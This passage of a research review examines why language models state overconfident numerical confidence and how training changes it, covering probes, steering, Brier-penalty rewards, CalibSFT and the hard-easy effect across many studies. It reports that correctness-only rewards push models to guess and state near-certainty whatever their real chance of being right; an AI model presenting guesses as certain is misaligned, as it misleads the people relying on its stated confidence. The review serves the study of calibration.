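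To reduce the overconfidence, they trained the finished chat models further on questions with known answers from the relevant field. ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. They also argue from theory that calibration and accuracy don't conflict until accuracy passes a certain threshold, and that preference-trained models are usually below it. If so, developers can make a chat model more capable without making it overconfident.

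The remedy's success is only weak evidence about the cause, though, because training on correct answers from the same field should lower confidence in wrong options whatever had inflated it. The argument also concerns probabilities over answer letters, so it doesn't directly explain why a model writes "95%". Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the numbers chat models state are often better calibrated than their probabilities, which suggests that the two can become miscalibrated separately. The timing does fit the argument, since Nakkiran and colleagues also saw most of the damage to answer agreement at the preference stage.

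### Grading that rewards a guess

A third explanation is how developers and benchmarks score answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) for the view that training teaches models to give an answer, even a wrong one, instead of recognising that they don't know. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of the usual reward for training models to reason, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

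If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing is always better than saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). Guessing is then worthwhile above 50% with a penalty of 1, and above 75% with a penalty of 3.

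Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. This share differs widely between current models, so frequent guessing doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of training a strong model, although the test doesn't show what the developers did differently.

Guessing is also different from overconfidence. A model that answers every question but states 20% confidence on its guesses could be perfectly calibrated, while one that declines most of the questions it can't answer could still state 99% on the rest and get a tenth of them wrong. A reward for correctness directly explains why models guess. Because that reward ignores stated confidence, it explains overconfidence only if models also learn to present their guesses as certain.

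### How the model produces the number

Some researchers have looked inside open-weight models to see where stated confidence comes from. Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a quantity rises steadily as the point moves in one direction, a simple formula called a linear probe can estimate it from the activations.

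Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two such probes on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One used activations from before the model began to answer to predict how often it would get a question right in 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The other predicted the confidence the model would state.

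The two probes read almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Single directions can mislead, so the researchers also compared a set of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as between random sets. The model therefore has information about its likely accuracy that its stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect.

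They steered the model by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to its activations as it wrote. On competition maths, this moved the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Directions taken from base models also changed the confidence of the chat versions, so post-training hadn't removed them.

The researchers then adjusted the steering strength for each question so that the model's stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's prediction. ECE on the maths problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the information is available and that steering can set the stated confidence. But that confidence is the probe's prediction, and the researchers trained the probe on graded answers, so the experiment doesn't explain why the model states a different confidence without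 steering.

Miao and Ungar also report that the confidence and accuracy directions point in opposite ways, with a similarity of −0.63, when one prompt asks for both a solution and a confidence. They attribute this to the reasoning interfering with the confidence. This explanation is doubtful because their prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it stated the number.

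*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of the network that raise expressed confidence, mainly in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers took wrong answers that a model was confident about, replaced them with the right answers, and selected the cases where confidence then dropped sharply. They then traced which connections produced the difference in confidence. About 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model accounted for most of the difference, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Most of the important components, which were in the middle and later layers, were the same across question sets.

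The researchers used ablation, which replaced a component's activity with an average taken from the prompts with the right answer inserted, and steering, which subtracted part of the difference between the two conditions. On questions about little-known facts, the best settings cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. On MMLU, ECE fell by only about a third for Qwen and a little over half for Llama. These results show that the components help inflate the stated confidence, but they don't show that the models had become better at spotting their errors.

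### Does the number depend on the answer?

A stated confidence ought to depend on the answer as well as the question. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this by giving a model up to 30 different answers to the same trivia question and recording the probability of each possible confidence score. They compared the distributions using a measure that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.69. Most values were close to 0, so the model's stated confidence was much the same whichever answer it saw. Its confidence stayed high even when the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens.

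They conclude that ignoring the answer is a main cause of overconfidence, but overconfidence could also make models appear to ignore the answer. A model that has learned to say 8 or 9 out of 9 for everything will report nearly the same confidence for every answer.

To test their explanation, Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. One part of the training objective requires the two confidence distributions to differ, without specifying which should be higher. Other parts require more confidence in the right answer and make the two confidences add up to 100%. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, adding just the difference requirement to ordinary language training cut ECE from 0.230 to 0.086, while adding just the 100% requirement cut it only to 0.211. The difference requirement makes the model attend to the answer, so its larger effect supports their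 explanation. The result was less clear for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where the difference requirement alone cut ECE from 0.277 to 0.205 and the 100% requirement alone did just as well.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a partly different account. It concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question once it has written the answer, and doesn't simply reuse the probabilities that produced it. Activations just before the answer explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations just after it explained about 75%. Changing the activations before the answer also had no effect on the stated confidence.

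The two findings are compatible if the judgement a model makes after answering has only a small effect on the confidence it states. A model might rate one answer as a better fit than another and still state 90% for the first and 85% for the second. In the substitution tests in *Wired for Overconfidence*, stated confidence hardly depended on whether the answer was true, which suggests a further limit.

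Models may also copy confident wording from their training text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studied this in OLMo models, whose training data are public. For each test question, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score. They estimated how strongly each document influenced the confidence the model stated.

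A ratio above 1 means that documents about the subject won more of these comparisons than documents about confidence. The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. The largest model seemed to rely more on general text about confidence, and the two smaller ones on text about the subject. One 13-billion-parameter model isn't enough to establish a trend with size. The study also didn't intervene, for example by removing the documents and retraining, and its search could find only documents with matching words. It is the weakest evidence of the five on what causes the number.

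### Changing the reward

Training offers a more direct test of the causes. If rewarding only correct answers makes a model overconfident, then changing the reward and nothing else should change its calibration. Damani and colleagues did this with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy received the usual reward of 1 or 0. The other also lost the squared error of its stated confidence, which is the Brier penalty:

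reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Stating q = p raises this to its maximum, p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model doesn't have to give up accuracy to state its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

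Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Qwen3-8B in September 2026, with maths problems for training. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence in both studies:

| Study and test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same task as training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
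| Wang and colleagues, maths | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, other tasks | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The correctness reward seems to improve calibration on the kind of question used for training and harm it on other kinds. In the study by Damani and colleagues, the improvement came entirely from accuracy, which rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on the training task. The trained model's Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, which are the values a model gets by stating 100% confidence every time. On other tasks, its accuracy hardly changed, and its Brier score and ECE again equalled its error rate.

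The same model's token probabilities for its final answers still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the training task, but its stated confidence no longer did. Adding the Brier penalty raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

### Training the model to use the whole scale

Even with the Brier reward, ECE on other tasks stayed between 0.21 and 0.31. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the confidence values that models state before reinforcement learning. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, and they prove that the strength of its push toward or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value. If a model states 30% in one reply out of 1,000,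 the push is at most a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst rewards, however appropriate 30% would be.

The accuracy of Qwen3-8B trained with the Brier reward fell by 39.1% from an easier maths test to a harder one, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts each question 50 times.
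2. Each attempt gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result. If 35 of the 50 attempts are right, the target is 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one, which still averages 70%.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises low numbers as often as high ones.
4. The model learns the confidence from all the examples, but the reasoning only from correct ones.

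With this preparation, the ECE of the Brier-reward model fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks. Its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other tasks. Four other reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration also improved on both measures. The preparation alone cut ECE on other tasks from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC there fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

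In Wang and colleagues' final tests, the Brier reward by itself raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824 on maths, although their training curves had shown no gain. A narrow range of starting confidence numbers therefore limits what a model can learn from the reward but doesn't make the reward useless.

A scoring rule can also work without reinforcement learning. ConfTuner applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence. Seo and colleagues compared it with their own method after training both on trivia alone. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with questions in logic as the unfamiliar task:

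| Method | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Logic: ECE | Logic: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.219 | 0.527 | 0.391 | 0.509 |
| ConfTuner | 0.057 | 0.827 | 0.184 | 0.714 |
| ADVICE | 0.062 | 0.774 | 0.119 | 0.578 |

The paper counts ADVICE as better in 19 of 24 comparisons on unfamiliar tasks, but its published results show 16. ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons on Gemma and Mistral, the two models where both methods used the same training data. But ConfTuner didn't always fix the level of confidence. On MMLU, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.515 to 0.708, while ECE went from 0.353 to 0.360.

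### Does reinforcement learning teach calibration?

Yuan and colleagues guessed that reinforcement learning had taught the early ChatGPT to recognise its uncertainty. The controlled experiments don't support this as a general rule. Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions with two different rewards. Depending on the reward, reinforcement learning produced either a nearly calibrated model or one that stated 100% confidence for everything.

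ChatGPT's reward came from human rankings of replies. Leng and colleagues tested reward models that also learned from preferences, and these gave higher scores to replies that expressed high confidence, whether the replies were good or bad. The guess could still be right about ChatGPT if its reward penalised confident errors, but settling this would require its reward model, which OpenAI has not released.

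## When confidence rises with accuracy and when it does not

The claim that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy can refer to three different comparisons, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another:

- **Across answers.** If one model answers two questions of the same kind, is the answer with the higher confidence more likely to be right?
- **Across difficulty.** When questions get harder and accuracy falls, does confidence fall as far?
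- **Across models.** Is a more accurate model also better calibrated?

### Across answers

A correlation between confidence and accuracy can change sign when a test mixes two kinds of question. Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions and 100 trick questions, and is a little surer on the trick questions because each one has a familiar wrong answer:

| Stated confidence | Ordinary questions right | Trick questions right | All questions right |
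|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 of 50 | – | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 90% | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| 100% | – | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Among both the ordinary questions and the trick questions, the more confident answers are right 10 percentage points more often. But over all 200 questions, accuracy falls from 80% to 30% as confidence rises, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. AUROC is 0.60 for the ordinary questions, 0.57 for the trick questions and 0.31 for the two combined.

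Mixing different kinds of questions can also create a correlation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every question of one kind and gets 80 of 100 right, and gives 50% to every question of another kind and gets 30 of 100 right. AUROC is 0.75 for the mixture but 0.50 within each kind, so a user who asks only one kind of question can't use the confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

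ChatGPT's negative correlation on modified arithmetic came from mixing ordinary and altered problems. Its positive correlations on the other datasets may also come partly from mixing easy and hard questions. A tester who knows which kind each question is can report AUROC separately for each kind. Otherwise, the tester can compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as the sensitivity measure in *Calibration Is Not Enough* does.

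### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3 to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study but added the comparison of easy and hard sets afterwards. They reported mean stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting every question equally in the published tables gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same 9-point gap.

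The size and direction of the gap depended on the questions. These are averages of the 11 models' published results:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (law-school logic problems) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
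| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

HaluEval doesn't really belong in the ranking by difficulty, because its 52.1% "accuracy" is the share of researcher-supplied answers that were right. The models rated those answers, so a model that spotted every false one would still score 52.1%. The prompt also presented each answer as the model's own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in their experiment that this framing raised confidence.

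Seven models got 29% to 45% of the logic problems right, with mean confidence between 64% and 90%. The other four got at least 95% right, and their confidence ranged from 4 points above their accuracy to 15 points below it. Overconfidence therefore depended on how hard the problems were for each model, though these results cover only 86 problems.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported a hard-easy effect in AI the year before Michael and colleagues called their own finding of one novel. GPT-4o got 94.8% of high-school biology questions right with an ECE of 0.029, and 35.0% of PhD-level chemistry questions right with an ECE of 0.485.

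Xu and colleagues also tried asking for confidence before the answer. They showed the model ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. This cut GPT-4o's ECE on the PhD-level chemistry questions to 0.161. But on college biology, where Llama 3 70B was already well calibrated, it raised that model's ECE from 0.014 to 0.171. The method mostly lowers confidence, which helps on hard questions and can hurt on easy ones. (The paper says it cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4%. The averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet seem to have been swapped, and GPT-4o's own results give 43%.)

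### LifeEval

SciQ and the logic problems differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived at least 25 years. It must guess the age at which he will die and estimate the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The person's sex, the age already reached and the permitted error (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

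The researchers scored each guess against life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For a guess g and a permitted error of r years, the true probability of success is

P = Σ S_i · q_i, summed over every age i from g − r to g + r

where S_i is the chance that a person of that sex and current age survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. If P is 35%, then 35% is the right confidence. So a single LifeEval answer can show that a stated confidence is wrong, as a single ordinary answer usually can't.

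A question's difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess succeeds. That probability averaged 56.8%, and the models' guesses came close, at 54.2% for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 52.8% for the other six. The models' age guesses were good, but their stated confidence often didn't match their chance of success. When the permitted error was 1 year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When the permitted error was 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

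| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The hard-easy slope is the increase in overconfidence for each unit of difficulty. It is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% regardless of how much error the question allowed.

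The difference between the two groups is large, but reasoning may not be the cause. The life tables are public, and some models seem to have learned them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the written explanations, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from the Claude models or GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers with no such evidence, though DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had only 35 to 45 of these each.

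The "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" labels are doubtful too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are labeled reasoning models but solved only 42% and 45% of the logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash is labeled a non-reasoning model but solved 96.5%, and its LifeEval slope of 0.192 was close to the average for reasoning models. Perhaps the Sonnet models ran without extended reasoning and Flash ran with it. Reasoning models also weren't better calibrated everywhere. For example, o3 was underconfident by 22 points on reading comprehension and 15 on science.

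### Why the hard-easy effect appears

The effect follows from simple arithmetic whenever confidence moves less than accuracy. Suppose that mean confidence c depends on accuracy a along a straight line:

c = α + b·a

Overconfidence is then

c − a = α − (1 − b)·a

If the slope b is less than 1, overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises and becomes underconfidence once accuracy passes α/(1 − b), where α is the intercept. On LifeEval, the true probability rose by 82.4 points from the smallest permitted error to the largest, while confidence rose by 46.3 points. That gives b = 0.56 and α = 0.29, so overconfidence becomes underconfidence at about 66% accuracy.

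It is harder to explain why b is below 1. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less between easy and hard questions than accuracy does. For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The model states 90% confidence when a question looks easy and 50% when it looks hard, but it misjudges a quarter of each kind. Its mean confidence is then 80% on the easy questions, which is 10 points too low, and 60% on the hard ones, which is 10 points too high.

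Better calibration would make this effect larger. A quarter of the questions that look easy to this model are actually hard, so it gets 80% of the easy-looking questions right, compared with 60% of the hard-looking ones. If it were perfectly calibrated, it would state those percentages as its confidence, and each would match its accuracy on the questions where it stated it. But its mean confidence would be 75% on the questions that are actually easy, which is 15 points too low, and 65% on those that are actually hard, which is 15 points too high.

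In *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014) consider decisions such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. They argue that even an observer who reasons perfectly will show a mismatch between belief and performance if the experimenter sorts the trials by a difficulty that the observer can't see. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* derives the hard-easy effect in the same way, from an observer who has to average over all possible signal strengths.

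Part of the gap between SciQ and the logic problems could arise because models aren't told how hard each question is. That can't explain the LifeEval results, because each LifeEval question states the permitted error. A model that knew the life tables and used them properly would give a confidence near 10% for the 1-year questions. The models either didn't know the probabilities well enough or didn't adjust their usual confidence far enough.

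Other explanations attribute the pattern to measurement. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers had paid too little attention to three statistical effects. The first is regression. The second comes from the ends of the scale. At 96% accuracy, mean confidence can be at most 4 points too high but can be much further too low, so errors in confidence tend to look like underconfidence. The third is that overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so it would fall as accuracy rises even if the confidences were random numbers.

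*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) derives the mathematical conditions for the effect and concludes that judges of every type will almost always show it. Finding it in a chat model is therefore unsurprising and gives little evidence about the cause. The size of the slope is more informative because it distinguishes DeepSeek-R1, which adjusted its confidence almost fully, from Claude Haiku 3, which didn't adjust.

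A test with more trick questions than people normally ask will lower a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence. TruthfulQA is designed this way, so overconfidence on it doesn't show how overconfident a model is in ordinary use.

### Difficulty that a model doesn't notice

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, made problems harder without making them look harder. He gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that sounded relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. In separate calls, the models rated each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

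The models rated the versions with the extra passage 0.18 points easier on average. This is only weak evidence that they became more confident, because the p-value was 0.07 and a difficulty rating isn't a stated confidence. It is safer to conclude that the difficulty ratings didn't rise to reflect the extra errors. Answer agreement didn't reflect them either, since answers were about as consistent across five runs with the passage as without it. However, the temperature was 0, which leaves little room for variation.

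The ratings weren't useless on the original problems. Akimitsu divided the combinations of model and problem into four groups by the model's rating of the original version:

| Rated difficulty of the original | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems but did not rank the others well, and the overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Adding the passage lowered accuracy most on the problems the models expected to be easiest. This is partly because the models had never solved 42% of the combinations in the hardest group, so accuracy on those couldn't fall. With the passage added, accuracy was almost the same for problems rated 1 to 4 as for those rated 6.6 to 7.5.

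### Are more accurate models better calibrated?

Calibration error can fall with no change in how a model judges its answers. Take a model that always states 95%:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

ECE is 0.95 minus accuracy, so it drops by 0.30 when accuracy rises by 30 points, while AUROC stays at chance.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, was 99% accurate on clean images and stated nearly the same high confidence every time. Its ECE was low, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.49, compared with 0.92 for a confidence signal read from inside the model. In the worst lighting the researchers tested, the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.650.

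*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in comparisons between open-weight models. It compared smaller models with larger ones, and models with reasoning on and off, on five question sets. The more accurate model's apparent advantage in ECE tended to be larger when the accuracy gap was wider, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two gaps over 40 comparisons.

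They then controlled for accuracy in three ways. The first kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweighted the stronger model's answers until its accuracy matched the weaker model's. The third had both models rate the same pool of answers. The model with the lower raw ECE remained better calibrated under all three controls in only 28% of 120 cases.

Those reversals don't all mean that the raw ranking was wrong, because the controls can introduce their own bias. In the example above, reweighting works as intended. To bring 90% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer counts as two-thirds of an answer and each wrong one as four, and the ECE becomes 0.35 at both levels of accuracy. But if the stronger model states 90% and is right 90% of the time, while the weaker one states 60% and is right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. After reweighting,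 the stronger model has an ECE of 0.30 and the weaker one still has zero. The control penalises the stronger model for stating higher confidence, which a perfectly calibrated model should do when it is right more often. AUROC, reported alongside signed overconfidence, avoids this problem.

A comparison of 15 chat models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several sizes of Llama, measured discrimination separately from calibration. It used about 21,000 multiple-choice questions and took the token probability of the chosen option as the confidence. More accurate models had clearly higher AUROC, meaning their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But accuracy did not correlate with calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right.

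That ability was useful despite the poor calibration. The researchers scored 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer, and used 20 labelled questions to choose each model's threshold for abstaining. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. But someone who sees only text can't use this method directly, and the result doesn't show that stated confidence ranks answers better as models improve.

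*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) finds lower calibration error in more accurate models, but attributes most of the improvement to accuracy itself. The two results are compatible if confidence behaved differently in the two groups of models. If every model is about 95% confident, the more accurate ones have lower ECE. But if confidence rises as much as accuracy, ECE can stay the same. For example, a model with 60% accuracy and 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.20, and so does a model with 80% accuracy and 100% confidence.

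### When examples in the prompt raise accuracy

An older line of research suggested that accuracy and calibration could pull against each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave Meta's LLaMA base models a growing number of worked examples in the prompt and measured the token probabilities of their answers. With fewer than four examples, accuracy and calibration error often rose together. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model on two of the eight tasks:

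| Examples in the prompt | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: ECE | Common-sense questions: accuracy | Common-sense questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.083 | 35.6% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.163 | 58.9% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.139 | 60.8% | 0.290 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.112 | 64.4% | 0.283 |
| 8 | 96.4% | 0.080 | 65.3% | 0.289 |

The first example raised ECE on six of the eight tasks and lowered it on two. On film reviews, most of the error after one example must have been underconfidence, because overconfidence can add at most 0.07 to the ECE of a model that is right 93% of the time. The model's accuracy had risen by 32 points, and its confidence had not risen enough to match, as in the hard-easy effect. More examples then reduced the error. On the common-sense questions, where the model also wrote out its reasoning, ECE stayed high.

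Newer work doesn't support a general trade-off. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) finds that accuracy usually rises with more examples while calibration error changes erratically. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models that handle images and text, the relation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across datasets depended on the model and the calibration method. Several methods often gave lower ECE on datasets where accuracy was higher, but one consistently gave higher ECE on them.

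### The three comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Study | Sign of the relation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across answers | Yuan and colleagues, four ordinary datasets | Confidence rises with accuracy | Some ability to judge answers, perhaps helped by a mix of easy and hard questions |
| Across answers | Yuan and colleagues, modified arithmetic | Slightly negative | Ordinary and altered problems mixed together |
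| Across answers | Müller and colleagues, ordinary post-trained models | None for stated confidence | The models state a few high numbers for almost everything |
| Across difficulty | Michael and colleagues, LifeEval | Positive, but confidence moves about half as far as accuracy | Poor knowledge of the probabilities, or too little adjustment |
| Across difficulty | Akimitsu, added passage | Accuracy falls, rated difficulty doesn't rise | The models don't notice what misleads them |
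| Across models | Test of 15 chat models with token probabilities | None for calibration error, positive for AUROC | Better ranking of answers, but the level of confidence stays wrong |
| Across models | Yang and colleagues | Calibration error falls as accuracy rises | Largely arithmetic, when confidence is high whatever the accuracy |
| Same model, more examples | Zhang and colleagues | Calibration error often rises with accuracy at first, then falls on some tasks | On film reviews, accuracy improves before confidence does |
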